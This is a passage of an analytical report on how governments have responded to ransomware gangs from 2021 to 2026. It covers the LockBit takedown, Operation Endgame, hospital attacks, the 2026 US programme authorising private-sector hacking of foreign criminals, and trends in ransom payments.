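On 18 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors announced that they had arrested four suspected members of another ransomware group, in an operation with the FBI. Antoniuk reports that police carried out 66 searches in Kyiv and 11 other regions. They tied the group, which had at least 27 members, to a wider network of more than 60 people, including former members of Conti, in eight jurisdictions.

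The network had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. An oil company paid roughly $5 million after an attack in August 2024. In May and June 2026 the network attacked Quantum Health, an American healthcare services company, which also paid $5 million. The network's members got in by phoning employees and pretending to be technical support, and they had built a system to make some of these calls with AI-generated voices. Police seized about $390,000 in cash, around 1% of the ransoms.

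Conti had been gone for more than four years by then, but some people who had worked for it were apparently still earning millions from ransomware. It isn't clear how many carried on, because the authorities haven't said which suspects came from Conti or which ransomware they used. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : coup de filet contre les anciens de Conti*, thinks the techniques point to two possible subgroups.

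The arrests also came five and a half years after the attack on Ireland, and the cases described in the Ukrainian court records are unrelated to it. The suspects' location mattered a great deal, as it did with the affiliate who attacked Kaseya. Ukraine has strong reason to help the FBI against a gang that sided with Russia, and police could go to the suspects' homes.

### Hospitals in the autumn of 2026

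Attacks on hospitals had become fairly routine by the autumn of 2026. On 26 October one hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre. The hospital diverted ambulances for about two hours and cancelled dozens of operations and appointments. It was working normally again by the Wednesday and paid no ransom, according to *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026).

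A new gang called BYOD claimed the attack and then apologised. "We have morals and we have a heart, we are not villains," it wrote. It said it hadn't known that the computers helped to treat patients and offered the decryption keys for free, but it kept the stolen data and offered to destroy people's personal information for $2,500. Like Conti and Black Basta, it was more willing to give up the key than the data. A free key has become something like a standard apology for attacking a hospital, and a gang loses little by offering one when the hospital can restore its own systems.

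EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reported that the FBI had begun a forensic analysis. The political measures that month were defensive. The Senate had already passed a bill expanding cybersecurity requirements for healthcare organisations. On the day of the New Mexico attack, the White House launched a six-month pilot to give rural hospitals free help from technology companies. It must have planned the pilot beforehand, so neither measure was a reaction to BYOD.

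The damage was worse in Guadeloupe, a French Caribbean island, where ransomware encrypted the databases of the largest hospital on 21 November. Doctors suspended radiotherapy, cancelled chemotherapy sessions and postponed surgery, although emergency care and dialysis continued. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that France's cybersecurity agency and prosecutors opened investigations, and that the health minister promised long-term funding for hospital security. Nobody had yet identified the attackers.

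As of early December, no government seems to have announced any action that damaged either attacker. It is too early to expect arrests, and the French can't go after a gang they haven't identified. But after the Colonial attack, the first damaging action came within about a day. Both hospital attacks drew the ordinary response of an investigation and a promise of better defences.

### Why these attacks weren't another Colonial

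The victim's country explains part of the difference. Ireland has nothing like Cyber Command, and its police could do little to a gang based in Russia. But Ascension is American, and the United States could have responded with the same agencies it had used against REvil. Britain could also have mounted a large operation, since its National Crime Agency had led the seizure of LockBit's site less than four months before the attack on Synnovis.

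The kind of harm seems to matter more. A fuel shortage affects nearly every driver in a region within days, and television crews can film the queues. A hospital attack harms people who are already ill, usually out of public view, and the extent of the harm may take months to establish. A year after the attack, long after ministers had moved on, King's College Hospital's trust announced its finding about the patient's death. By measures that don't depend on how governments react, the Irish attack was worse than Colonial's. The pipeline was shut for six days, while the HSE took more than four months to decrypt its servers. If there is a visibility threshold, it depends less on how much harm an attack does than on how many people notice it in the first week.

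All three attacks also came close to other attacks, which made them less likely to get attention. Conti hit Ireland while Washington was busy with DarkSide, and the attacks on JBS and Kaseya soon followed. The Ascension attack came 11 weeks after the one on Change Healthcare, and the Synnovis attack came soon after that. Each new attack was less shocking than the last, and officials already had a list of gangs to pursue. But this timing can explain only a delay, and governments have had more than two years to turn to Qilin, which has become the largest gang in the world in that time.

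The gangs also reacted differently. DarkSide's operators probably panicked and took their affiliates' money. Conti paid its hackers salaries, so it had less to gain from running off with one round of ransoms and more to lose by shutting down. Black Basta's members were afraid too, but they decided to wait. When the FBI didn't take down their sites that summer, they had less reason to be afraid the next time.

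## LockBit and the move to standing campaigns, 2024 to 2026

No single notorious attack seems to have prompted the FBI's operation against ALPHV in December 2023, or several of the biggest operations since. In 2024 police took on LockBit, then the largest gang, and began a long campaign against the criminals who sell access to many gangs. In August 2026 the US president ordered a programme under which private companies could hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Campaigns like these can target a gang even if it hasn't made the news. They seriously damaged LockBit, but there is little sign so far that these campaigns have reduced ransomware overall.

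### Why police chose LockBit

LockBit had been running since early 2020, and Trend Micro estimates that it accounted for 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023. In Britain it had attacked more than 200 businesses and some major public service providers, according to the UK government's *UK and allies sanction prolific cyber hacker*.

Police learned how large the gang was only after getting into its systems. Affiliates had built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. But building an attack probably means generating a copy of the ransomware, and many copies may never have reached a victim. The agency found that at least 2,110 victims had negotiated in some way. The Stack, a technology news site, put the number of attacks in the same period at more than 2,500, which is probably closer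 to the real number.

US officials said LockBit had earned over $500 million in ransoms. The operator usually took 20%, which would be about $100 million.

LockBit had some well-known victims, including Boeing, from which it demanded about $200 million, and it targeted over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies. But the NCA presented LockBit as a target because of the total harm it had done, calling it "once the world's most harmful cyber crime group". If there is a threshold for accumulated harm, LockBit took four years to cross it, about three times as long as the average gang in the Australian study lasted.

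### Using the leak site against the gang

The National Crime Agency led police from ten countries in the operation, called Cronos. According to the agency, they broke into LockBit's systems, copied its data, took control of the systems, and finally locked the gang out.

At about 8 pm on 19 February 2024, Trend Micro noticed that several of LockBit's sites had stopped loading. An hour later they were back with a notice that the NCA controlled them. The next day police restored the leak site's design, including the countdown timers that LockBit had used to threaten victims, but the timers now counted down to press releases, indictments and offers of decryption keys. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel saw a personal message saying that police had taken it over and might contact them.

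Police also published the list of affiliates, 194 by the NCA's count. The public learned little from it because most of the usernames were common first names that their owners probably didn't use elsewhere. A few, such as Finn and Stanton, matched names that members of Conti had used. But affiliates couldn't know how much the police had beyond what was in the panel.

The list also suggests that some affiliates moved to LockBit from ALPHV, a rival gang, to escape a police operation. Twenty affiliates joined LockBit in December 2023, about twice the usual monthly rate, just as the FBI was disrupting ALPHV. LockBit's leader, who called himself LockBitSupp, had been advertising for ALPHV's affiliates. Police then seized LockBit's own systems in February 2024.

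LockBitSupp had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, and he doubled the offer when the police began a countdown to a revelation about him. When the countdown ended, the police gave little more than a hint that he had been talking to them, which many criminals found anticlimactic. But within an hour, people on Telegram were spreading rumors that he was an informer. He couldn't easily respond, because the two main Russian-language crime forums, XSS and Exploit, had banned him shortly before the operation.

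On 7 May, Britain, the United States and Australia identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, froze his assets and banned him from travelling. American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him. The reward for information leading to his arrest or conviction was up to $10 million, the same amount he had originally offered to anyone who could identify him. The sanctions also made it legally risky for victims to pay his gang, a risk that had already hurt Conti badly.

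The NCA used what it had found to show that LockBit broke its promises. The gang hadn't routinely deleted stolen data after victims paid, and some of its decryption tools didn't work. In December 2022, after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, LockBitSupp apologised, gave the hospital a free key, and announced that he had thrown the affiliate out for breaking the rules. But the affiliate stayed until the police seized the site, and in that time he built 127 more attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms.

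That discovery casts doubt on other gangs' bans on attacking hospitals too, because LockBit faked the punishment for breaking its own ban in at least this case. LockBitSupp wanted the public to believe that he was restraining his affiliates, which suggests that he worried about attention, but not enough to give up an affiliate who earned him money.

Police also made LockBit look unprofitable for new affiliates. Up to 114 of its 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join but never received a ransom. The NCA said it would pursue them anyway.

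### How much of LockBit was left?

LockBit had a new leak site within a week. The first "victim" it listed was the FBI's website, but when the timer ran out there were no FBI files, only a long statement from LockBitSupp. New names then appeared quickly, and judging by their number alone, the gang seemed to have recovered.

Trend Micro checked the 95 victims that LockBit posted over roughly the next month. More than two-thirds had been attacked before the police operation. Another seven names disappeared from the site before anyone could date the attacks, and 14 victims had no published data. If those groups don't overlap, about ten victims might have been attacked after the operation. Some of the names LockBit posted in March had also recently appeared on other gangs' sites, mostly ALPHV's. LockBit favoured victims in countries whose police had taken part in Cronos. It also posted victims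 in batches, which would be consistent with a single person maintaining the site.

Leak-site totals are therefore a poor measure of whether a disruption worked, because a gang that has lost its affiliates' trust has more reason to invent victims. Trend Micro's monitoring, which didn't rely on the leak site, showed a clear drop in infections. In the three weeks after the operation, the company found only one small cluster of new attacks, mainly in South Korea, and one of those attackers asked for just $2,800.

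In May the NCA reported that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February. The figure covers fewer than three months and only one country. It also comes from the agency that ran the operation, which didn't give the underlying numbers, but it is consistent with Trend Micro's monitoring. The NCA also thought the remaining attacks came from less skilled affiliates and did less damage.

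The agency said the number of active affiliates had dropped to 69. Only 148 of the 194 affiliates on the list had ever built an attack, so the fairer comparison is with 148, which makes the drop just over half. LockBitSupp had forced some of the missing affiliates out himself when he searched the accounts for infiltrators and removed anyone who hadn't brought in a ransom. He also began asking new affiliates for a deposit, which may have kept some police out but can't have helped recruitment. At least one seller of access to hacked companies advertised that he wouldn't deal with anyone from LockBit.

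Unlike DarkSide's operators, Khoroshev kept his gang's name. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit's rebuilt control panel and published its database, including chats with victims. It was the second time in 15 months that affiliates' messages had been exposed. The gang released a fifth version of its ransomware that September, and by early 2026 it was naming new victims again. By then Qilin was the largest gang, though it doesn't dominate the trade as LockBit did. The number of victims Qilin claimed in three months this autumn is about 17% of the number all gangs claimed in the first three months of 2026.

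Cronos therefore suppressed LockBit for about a year and a half, longer than the one-year threshold for lasting damage. It is the clearest case so far of a government response shrinking a gang that had grown too big. The benefit to the public is much less clear, because three other gangs attacked Change Healthcare, Ascension and Synnovis, and those attacks all happened or reached their worst stage within four months of the operation.

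Seizing LockBit's panel also helped past victims. By May 2024 police had more than 2,500 decryption keys and had contacted nearly 240 British victims to offer support. As with ALPHV, they used the keys much more openly than the FBI did after the Kaseya attack.

### Operation Endgame and the sellers of access

Police in several of the same countries have also been running Operation Endgame, a campaign against the malware that gets ransomware gangs into their victims' networks. It began with the server seizures that followed the attack on Ascension in May 2024. A gang can quickly change its name, but it still needs a way into companies' networks, and one supplier of access may serve many gangs. Shutting down a supplier could therefore, in principle, do more good than shutting down a gang.

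In November 2026 the campaign struck three kinds of malware:

- Gootloader, which infects computers so that its owners can sell access to them
- StealC, which steals saved passwords and similar data
- CastleRAT, which lets an intruder control a computer from a distance

Gootloader's owners delivered it through hacked websites, often by tricking people into downloading it. They combined infected machines into a botnet, a network of computers that a criminal controls remotely, and used it to infect others. According to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), investigators removed the malware from over 100 servers with a court's permission and seized the American web domains the criminals used to control it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, helped find and notify the owners of infected machines.

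The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Ransomware gangs had used it to attack at least 44 victims in the United States, who lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each. UnitedHealth lost about 100 times that total in the Change Healthcare attack.

Gootloader therefore helps test whether staying inconspicuous keeps a criminal business safe. Few people outside the security industry had heard of it, and the public had no fuel queues or cancelled operations to blame on it, though its targets did include the Pentagon. International police acted against it anyway, but they took eight years, and a business that can expect to last that long is under little pressure to stay small.

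Police had also targeted StealC before, evidently without putting it out of use. Its customers are probably easy to win back. LockBit's affiliate list included several accounts that Trend Micro thinks the gang had set up to test StealC, and a gang like that mainly cares whether the product works. Trend Micro makes a similar point about Emotet and Qakbot, two older malware networks that reappeared within months of successful takedowns. Exposure can ruin a ransomware operator, but a malware seller who loses his servers can rebuild them and offer the same product.

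Prices also give a rough idea of whether the campaign is working. The average price of access has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2023, but it should have risen if police had made access scarce. Demand may also have fallen, since fewer victims now pay, so the drop doesn't prove that Endgame has failed, but it does make it unlikely that gangs are struggling to find a way in.

### Washington turns to private companies

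By 2026, governments had been hacking ransomware gangs for years. Cyber Command, for example, hijacked REvil's site in 2021. Governments had also relied on companies for information and technical help. The Trump administration wanted to let companies do some of the hacking themselves.

In March 2026 the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. It wasn't clear how far this promise went. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said later that month that he was not talking about companies engaging in an offensive campaign. He wanted them to share what they could see on their networks so that the government could act.

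Executive Order 14390, signed on 6 March and published as the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), had meanwhile given several departments 120 days to write a plan against cybercrime and scam centres. The plan had to name the foreign groups responsible, propose ways to dismantle them, and create a unit to coordinate this work inside the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body that Trump had set up under an immigration order in 2025. The unit could involve companies "as appropriate".

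The order also told the State Department to demand that foreign governments act against criminals on their territory, and to ensure that governments that tolerated them faced consequences, such as sanctions, trade penalties, cuts in aid or the expulsion of complicit diplomats. Biden had made similar demands of Putin in 2021 in response to particular attacks, but Trump's order made the pressure a standing policy, at least on paper.

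On 12 August Trump signed a memorandum that went beyond what Cairncross had described in March. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the National Coordination Center to create a programme in which vetted American companies can conduct surveillance and effects operations. In a surveillance operation, the company collects information by secretly entering a computer system without the owner's permission. In an effects operation, it can manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data.

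### Who approves an operation

Two executive directors run the programme, one chosen by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security. An operation would go roughly like this:

1. A company passes vetting and signs a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the company loses if it breaks the terms.
2. The company collects information about a criminal group, including from other businesses and from federal, state or local agencies, and proposes an operation to the center.
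3. Officials check that the target qualifies and that the plan won't interfere with work by other police, military or intelligence agencies. If it affects an American, the Justice Department makes sure that it has any court approval it needs.
4. The directors consult each other. The one whose department is responsible can then approve the operation, and the company must have written approval before it acts.
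5. The company carries out the operation under federal supervision. If it strays into a computer in the United States or one that an American controls, it has to stop and report the mistake.

The directors can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or anything that would count as a use of force under international law. A classified annex governs parts of the process.

The definition of a target is the most interesting part for the idea of a visibility threshold. It covers any foreign group that commits cybercrime against the American government, an American or American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. It sets no minimum size or level of harm, so a gang that has robbed one small American company qualifies as much as Qilin does.

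Somebody will still have to choose which criminals to target, and ransomware gangs are only one option. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) justifies the programme mainly by the $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cybercrime in 2025, about 25 times that year's known ransom payments worldwide. Romance scammers and fake investment sites might therefore get more attention than LockBit's successors. The companies' incentives could also matter. They can sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats, so a gang that robs large companies may attract more proposals than one that robs schools.

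### Gangs with friends in Moscow

Many of the most likely targets are Russian, and their ties to the Russian state are hard to establish. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, told Defense One that it is often impossible to work out the exact relationship (*The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*). American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's main security service, with directing the criminal hackers who breached Yahoo, and one of those hackers was also stealing for himself. The alleged leader of the gang Evil Corp worked for the FSB while his organisation robbed banks and companies.

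The memorandum requires officials to presume that a group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, read the definition as covering gangs that receive state support, provided that no clear intelligence shows a government wholly directs them, and the text supports this reading. A gang like Evil Corp, which did some jobs for the FSB and stole plenty for itself, would probably be a lawful target. Shah and Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum forbids attacks on groups associated with a state, but that seems too strong.

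The obvious danger is hitting the wrong people. Justin Sherman, who runs a Washington research firm, pointed out that companies have incomplete information and that agencies can share only some of their secrets with them, so companies are "bound to get it wrong some of the time". Criminals also work from computers they have hijacked without the owners' knowledge, so an attack on a server used by a gang might damage one that belongs to a dentist.

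CSIS suggests that the government give the participating companies a list of approved targets, along with the intelligence behind it. That would reduce mistakes, but the programme would lose much of its speed, which is its main appeal. Working out who a gang really answers to can take months, and by then the gang may have moved its servers.

Daniel also saw an advantage in the ambiguity. If American companies attack a known criminal gang, Moscow has to either put up with it or object and risk admitting a connection to the gang. He said this would "call the Russians' bluff". It would work best against gangs that Russia merely tolerates, which is most of them, according to the British agencies. But he warned that an operation that accidentally hit Russian intelligence officers could have much greater consequences. Sherman thought the United States should do more against Russian hackers despite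 the uncertainty, though he didn't think a bolder policy would make attribution easier.

Criminals, as well as the state, could retaliate. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that badly judged operations could lead hostile governments to step up their own attacks in coordination with criminals. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, said that companies might "paint the target on themselves" if their role became public. CSIS says some companies fear for their employees' safety, particularly because the administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organisations.

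Earlier disruptions give this some support. ALPHV told its affiliates to attack hospitals after the FBI seized its site, and that instruction may have contributed to real attacks. LockBitSupp responded to Cronos by looking for access to government and school networks, but he mostly relisted old victims with new dates. A gang may therefore retaliate after a disruption, but its retaliation may be ineffective.

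American diplomacy could also hold the programme back. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, briefly paused Cyber Command's operations against Russia in 2025 while the administration pursued talks on Ukraine. The programme's procedures must include coordination with the State Department, and Painter expected sensitive talks with Moscow to influence which operations went ahead. If so, Russian gangs would get some protection whenever relations improved. Russia has also let diplomacy influence how it treats hackers, arresting them when it suited its diplomatic aims.

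### Legal doubts and a slow start

American law generally forbids companies to break into other people's computers, with some exceptions for law enforcement, as WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* explains. The memorandum relies on those exceptions by treating every operation as part of federal law enforcement. Clarke and colleagues ask whether that makes the companies government agents who are bound by the constitutional limits on searches, and what protects them from lawsuits. The memorandum's public text also does not specify who would be responsible if a company followed an approved plan based on bad intelligence. Shah and Harding want Congress to give participants blanket legal protection and review it after a year.

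The directors had until 11 October to agree operating procedures, according to *White House Establishes Program*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. They can't approve any operation without those procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that four days after the deadline, the government was still moving to staff the programme's leadership and hadn't settled how to pay companies or protect them.

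As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported an operation under the programme. The Gootloader action came three months after the memorandum, and the Justice Department credited it to the president's cyber strategy, but it was a conventional operation by the department, the FBI and foreign police under court warrants. A company could have begun a surveillance operation in secret, since such operations are meant to go undetected, but that seems unlikely given the state of the programme in October. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027, but it goes to White House officials, so the public may not learn much from it. CSIS recommends starting with a pilot such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, where the government could return the money if it took the wrong person's.

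## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below sets out the seven main cases. Each response lag runs from the day the attack came to light.

| Attack and gang | Harm | What governments did | Response lag | Fate of the name | Fate of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 (DarkSide) | Fuel shortages on the US East Coast | Had servers switched off, seized one ransom | 1 day to the first servers, 6 days to the gang's reported loss of its own, 31 days to the bitcoin seizure | Closed within a week, returned as BlackMatter | Many later worked for ALPHV |
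| Irish health service, May 2021 (Conti) | Months of disrupted hospital care | Seized web domains, later imposed sanctions | About 16 weeks to the domains, 21 months to the sanctions | Grew for most of a year, dissolved in 2022 after backing Russia's invasion | Many joined other gangs |
| Kaseya, July 2021 (REvil) | Up to 1,500 businesses locked out of their files | Obtained the key, hijacked the gang's site, made arrests | 19 days to the key's release, 98 to the affiliate's arrest, 107 to the gang's collapse | Never recovered | Affiliate in a US prison, alleged leaders still wanted |
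| Change Healthcare, February 2024 (ALPHV) | US medical payments stopped for weeks | Seized the gang's sites nine weeks before the attack | No damaging action known after the attack | Closed after 13 days in an exit scam | Three affiliates jailed over earlier attacks |
| Ascension, May 2024 (Black Basta) | Disrupted care at about 140 hospitals | Published an advisory, briefly detained the leader | No takedown of the gang's sites | Lasted about eight more months | Alleged leader identified |
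| Synnovis, June 2024 (Qilin) | Delayed cancer treatment, one death | Infiltrated the gang over a different attack | 722 days to the first arrest of a suspected leading member | Became the largest gang in the world | One suspected developer extradited to Germany |
| No single attack (LockBit) | Thousands of attacks over four years | Seized its systems, named and sanctioned its leader | About four years from the gang's start | Badly weakened, partly revived, then shrank again | Leader charged, alleged developer arrested in Israel |

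Governments took between one day and about two years to respond, and the amount of harm an attack caused is a poor guide to how quickly they acted. Preparation seems to matter more. The FBI already had a team working on DarkSide when Colonial called, and an ally got into REvil's servers either before the Kaseya attack or very soon after it.

What happened to the attackers depended mostly on where they were. Police caught affiliates and developers in Poland, Japan, Israel and the United States, but none of the seven gangs' alleged leaders appears to be in a Western prison.

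### What happened to 134 gangs

Seven cases are too few to test the idea of a visibility threshold. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) looked at many more in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, using a list of 12,250 victims that 134 gangs had named on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They searched Google for each gang with each of five interventions: arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, released decryption tools and seized leak sites. They checked the results against other lists and interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts.

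The search produced 29 interventions. In 12 of them the gang had already stopped or changed its name, which left 17 that could show how a gang responded.

In the study, gangs with more victims, and with more large companies among those victims, were more likely to face a government intervention. Neither the number of victims in critical sectors nor the number of American victims made a significant difference. This suggests that governments respond to accumulated harm more than to the kind of target. But the analysis counted a pipeline and a small clinic as one critical victim each, so it couldn't detect the effect of a single notorious attack.

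Governments were also slow. On average, arrests came 399 days after a gang named its first victim, and operations that combined several measures came after 604 days. The average gang in the Australian study lasted only about 500 days.

After the 17 usable interventions, eight gangs carried on, seven stopped and two rebranded. The claim that police disrupt about half the gangs they target is based on these counts. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* credited the Dutch police, with whom Meurs had worked for four years. In the study's data, however, the Netherlands took part in six of the 29 interventions and the United States in 20.

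The seven stops are weaker evidence than they seem. Egregor appears to account for two of them, because French and Ukrainian police arrested affiliates of the gang in February 2021 and police took down its site six days later. Another appears to be DarkSide, but the researchers weren't sure that police had taken down its site, and the study separately lists the gang as having become BlackMatter. The study credits a further stop to sanctions, but all five sanctions in its appendix came after the targeted gang had named its last victim.

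That leaves four gangs that governments fairly clearly stopped: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. In all four cases, police arrested people and seized the leak site. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one, but their clearest examples of success suggest that a single large one works better.

Even Hive did not disappear completely. Its operators said they had sold their software to a new gang, Hunters International. In 2024 that gang carried out 4.5% of attacks outside the United States, according to *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), by the American intelligence centre CTIIC.

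The study also has a statistical problem. Its test showed only that the share of targeted gangs that stopped was greater than zero, but gangs often stop without police action. A better test would compare the targeted gangs with similar gangs that nobody had targeted. The study acknowledges that it can't establish cause with so few cases.

They also reported that gangs that survived an intervention typically had fewer victims afterwards. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.143), and the totals cover very different lengths of time. ALPHV, for example, named 687 victims in about 25 months before the FBI's operation and 64 in about ten weeks after it, which is roughly 27 a month in both periods. Black Basta's rate also hardly changed after researchers released a decryption tool for its ransomware. LockBit's "after" figure covers only two weeks, when it was mostly relisting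 old victims.

Six people who allegedly laundered money for Clop, another gang, were arrested in June 2021. Clop had 66 victims before the arrests and 464 in the 33 months after them. A gang can replace money launderers more easily than leaders.

These findings don't show that disruption fails, because a gang's victim count just after an operation may be a poor measure of how badly it was hurt. ALPHV kept up its pace for ten weeks and then collapsed. But the study is better evidence that some gangs stop when police arrest their members and seize their sites than that the surviving gangs shrink.

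### Are the famous cases misleading?

People remember the Colonial attack partly because of what the American government did next. If researchers pick cases because the state acted, they will find that notorious attacks lead to state action. The hospital cases help correct for this, but some are well known because the gangs went unpunished.

Meurs and colleagues face a similar problem, which they call the searchlight effect. They found interventions by searching the first three pages of Google results, so they would have missed unpublicised operations. Police usually have more reason to announce a success than a failure, which probably makes interventions look more effective than they are. Interventions had targeted at most 25 of the 134 gangs.

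A fairer test starts with a list of serious attacks that somebody drew up without regard to the response. CTIIC published something close to this for 2024. It picked out six attacks:

- Change Healthcare, by ALPHV
- one of the 50 largest American companies, which paid a record $75 million to Dark Angels
- Ascension, by Black Basta
- CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers, by BlackSuit
- the Port of Seattle, by Rhysida
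- Blue Yonder, which makes supply-chain software, by Termite

The same timeline lists the year's main disruptions. Police acted against LockBit three times, arrested and charged members of a group called Scattered Spider, took down a gang called Dispossessor, and shut down 47 cryptocurrency exchanges that criminals used. None of the six gangs behind the serious attacks was a named target.

One year is a short window, since a big operation can take longer to prepare. The FBI had disrupted ALPHV just before the year began, and American and European police seized BlackSuit's sites in July 2025, 13 months after the attack on CDK. Still, if a notorious attack reliably drew a concentrated response, at least one of the six gangs should have faced one that year. The cases from 2021 therefore make the response look more reliable than it is.

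### Payments and victims since 2020

Ransomware might still grow overall if large gangs faced a cap, but a crackdown that frightened gangs of every size should reduce the totals.

| Year | Ransoms traced by Chainalysis | Attacks or named victims worldwide | Incidents in reports to the US Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $694 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | 2,593 | 1,206 |
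| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 4,591 | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 5,289 | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | nearly 8,000 | – |

Koven (2022), who presented Chainalysis's data to a Senate committee, put total ransomware payments in 2021 at $712 million, before the company's usual upward revisions. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* reported that payments fell by $416 million to $567 million in 2022, which implies a 2021 total of $983 million. Chainalysis had already raised the 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The 2020 figure is an early estimate and may be too low.

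The worldwide counts for 2022 to 2024 are from CTIIC, and the 2025 count is from Poddar's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). The last column comes from banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) analysed.

Ransom payments rose in 2021, the year of the Colonial and Kaseya attacks, then fell by 42% in 2022. The war in Ukraine contributed to the fall by dividing gangs and making victims afraid to pay Conti, and the pursuit of REvil may have contributed too. Payments more than doubled in 2023, so if the 2021 crackdown did limit ransomware, the effect lasted about a year.

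The fall in 2024 has lasted longer and is more likely to be the result of police work. Payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, after the operations against ALPHV and LockBit. Those two gangs had taken nearly a third of all the money reported over three years, so breaking them could plausibly reduce the total by that much.

However, total payments fell only some time after police struck both gangs. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that they were about 2% higher in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, then slowed by about 35% after July. The $75 million paid to Dark Angels accounts for some of the delay, since without it first-half payments would have been about 14% lower than a year earlier.

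For years, victims had also been growing less willing to pay. Chainalysis put the share who paid at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The exact levels are doubtful, because Chainalysis wrote in its own report on 2024 that fewer than half of that year's recorded incidents had led to payment. But Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, also found a low rate. Nearly 80% of the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment, according to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

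Companies now have better backups, regulators watch payments more closely, and some governments have introduced payment bans or reporting laws. Victims have also learned that gangs don't reliably delete stolen data, partly because police found proof in files they seized from LockBit.

Attacks increased while payments fell. Gangs collected about $272,000 for every victim counted in 2023 and about $103,000 in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, gangs named a record 2,830 victims, according to Check Point's count in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). The research company Comparitech counted 2,627, also a record, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

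### Where the attacks went

After the operation against LockBit, attacks shifted to other gangs more readily than income did. LockBit's income fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024. Many affiliates of LockBit and ALPHV moved to RansomHub, the gang that tried to extort Change Healthcare a second time. CTIIC found that use of RansomHub's ransomware grew by 66% in the second half of the year. By one researcher's count, RansomHub named more victims in 2024 than any other gang.

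Even so, Lizzie Cookson of Coveware told Chainalysis that no group had quickly taken over the two gangs' market share, as rivals had after earlier closures. Both accounts can be right, because a gang can name hundreds of victims without persuading many of them to pay. Akira was the only one of the ten highest-earning gangs in the first half of 2024 to increase its activity in the second half.

Meurs and colleagues concluded that displacement was limited, but they measured only whether a gang rebranded and whether its own victims changed. They wouldn't have counted an affiliate's move from LockBit to RansomHub as displacement, even if the affiliate attacked the same company the following week.

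The ransomware trade has also split into smaller gangs. Recorded Future counted 56 new leak sites in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. Davison reported that the ten largest gangs' share of named victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third. In the third quarter, 117 gangs named victims, 42 of them for the first time, and LockBit dropped out of the top ten.

This looks like a limit on how large gangs can grow, but police operations alone don't explain the timing. Two years after the LockBit operation, the top ten gangs' share of named victims rose from 57% to 71% in six months, then fell. No comparable operation against the leading gangs came before the fall. Qilin and The Gentlemen together still accounted for a quarter of all named victims.

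Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, argues that breaking one gang no longer guarantees a wider effect when affiliates care more about access and tools than about a gang's name. He made this argument in Chainalysis's report on 2025, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, and recommended going after the suppliers that many gangs share.

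### Did gangs choose smaller victims?

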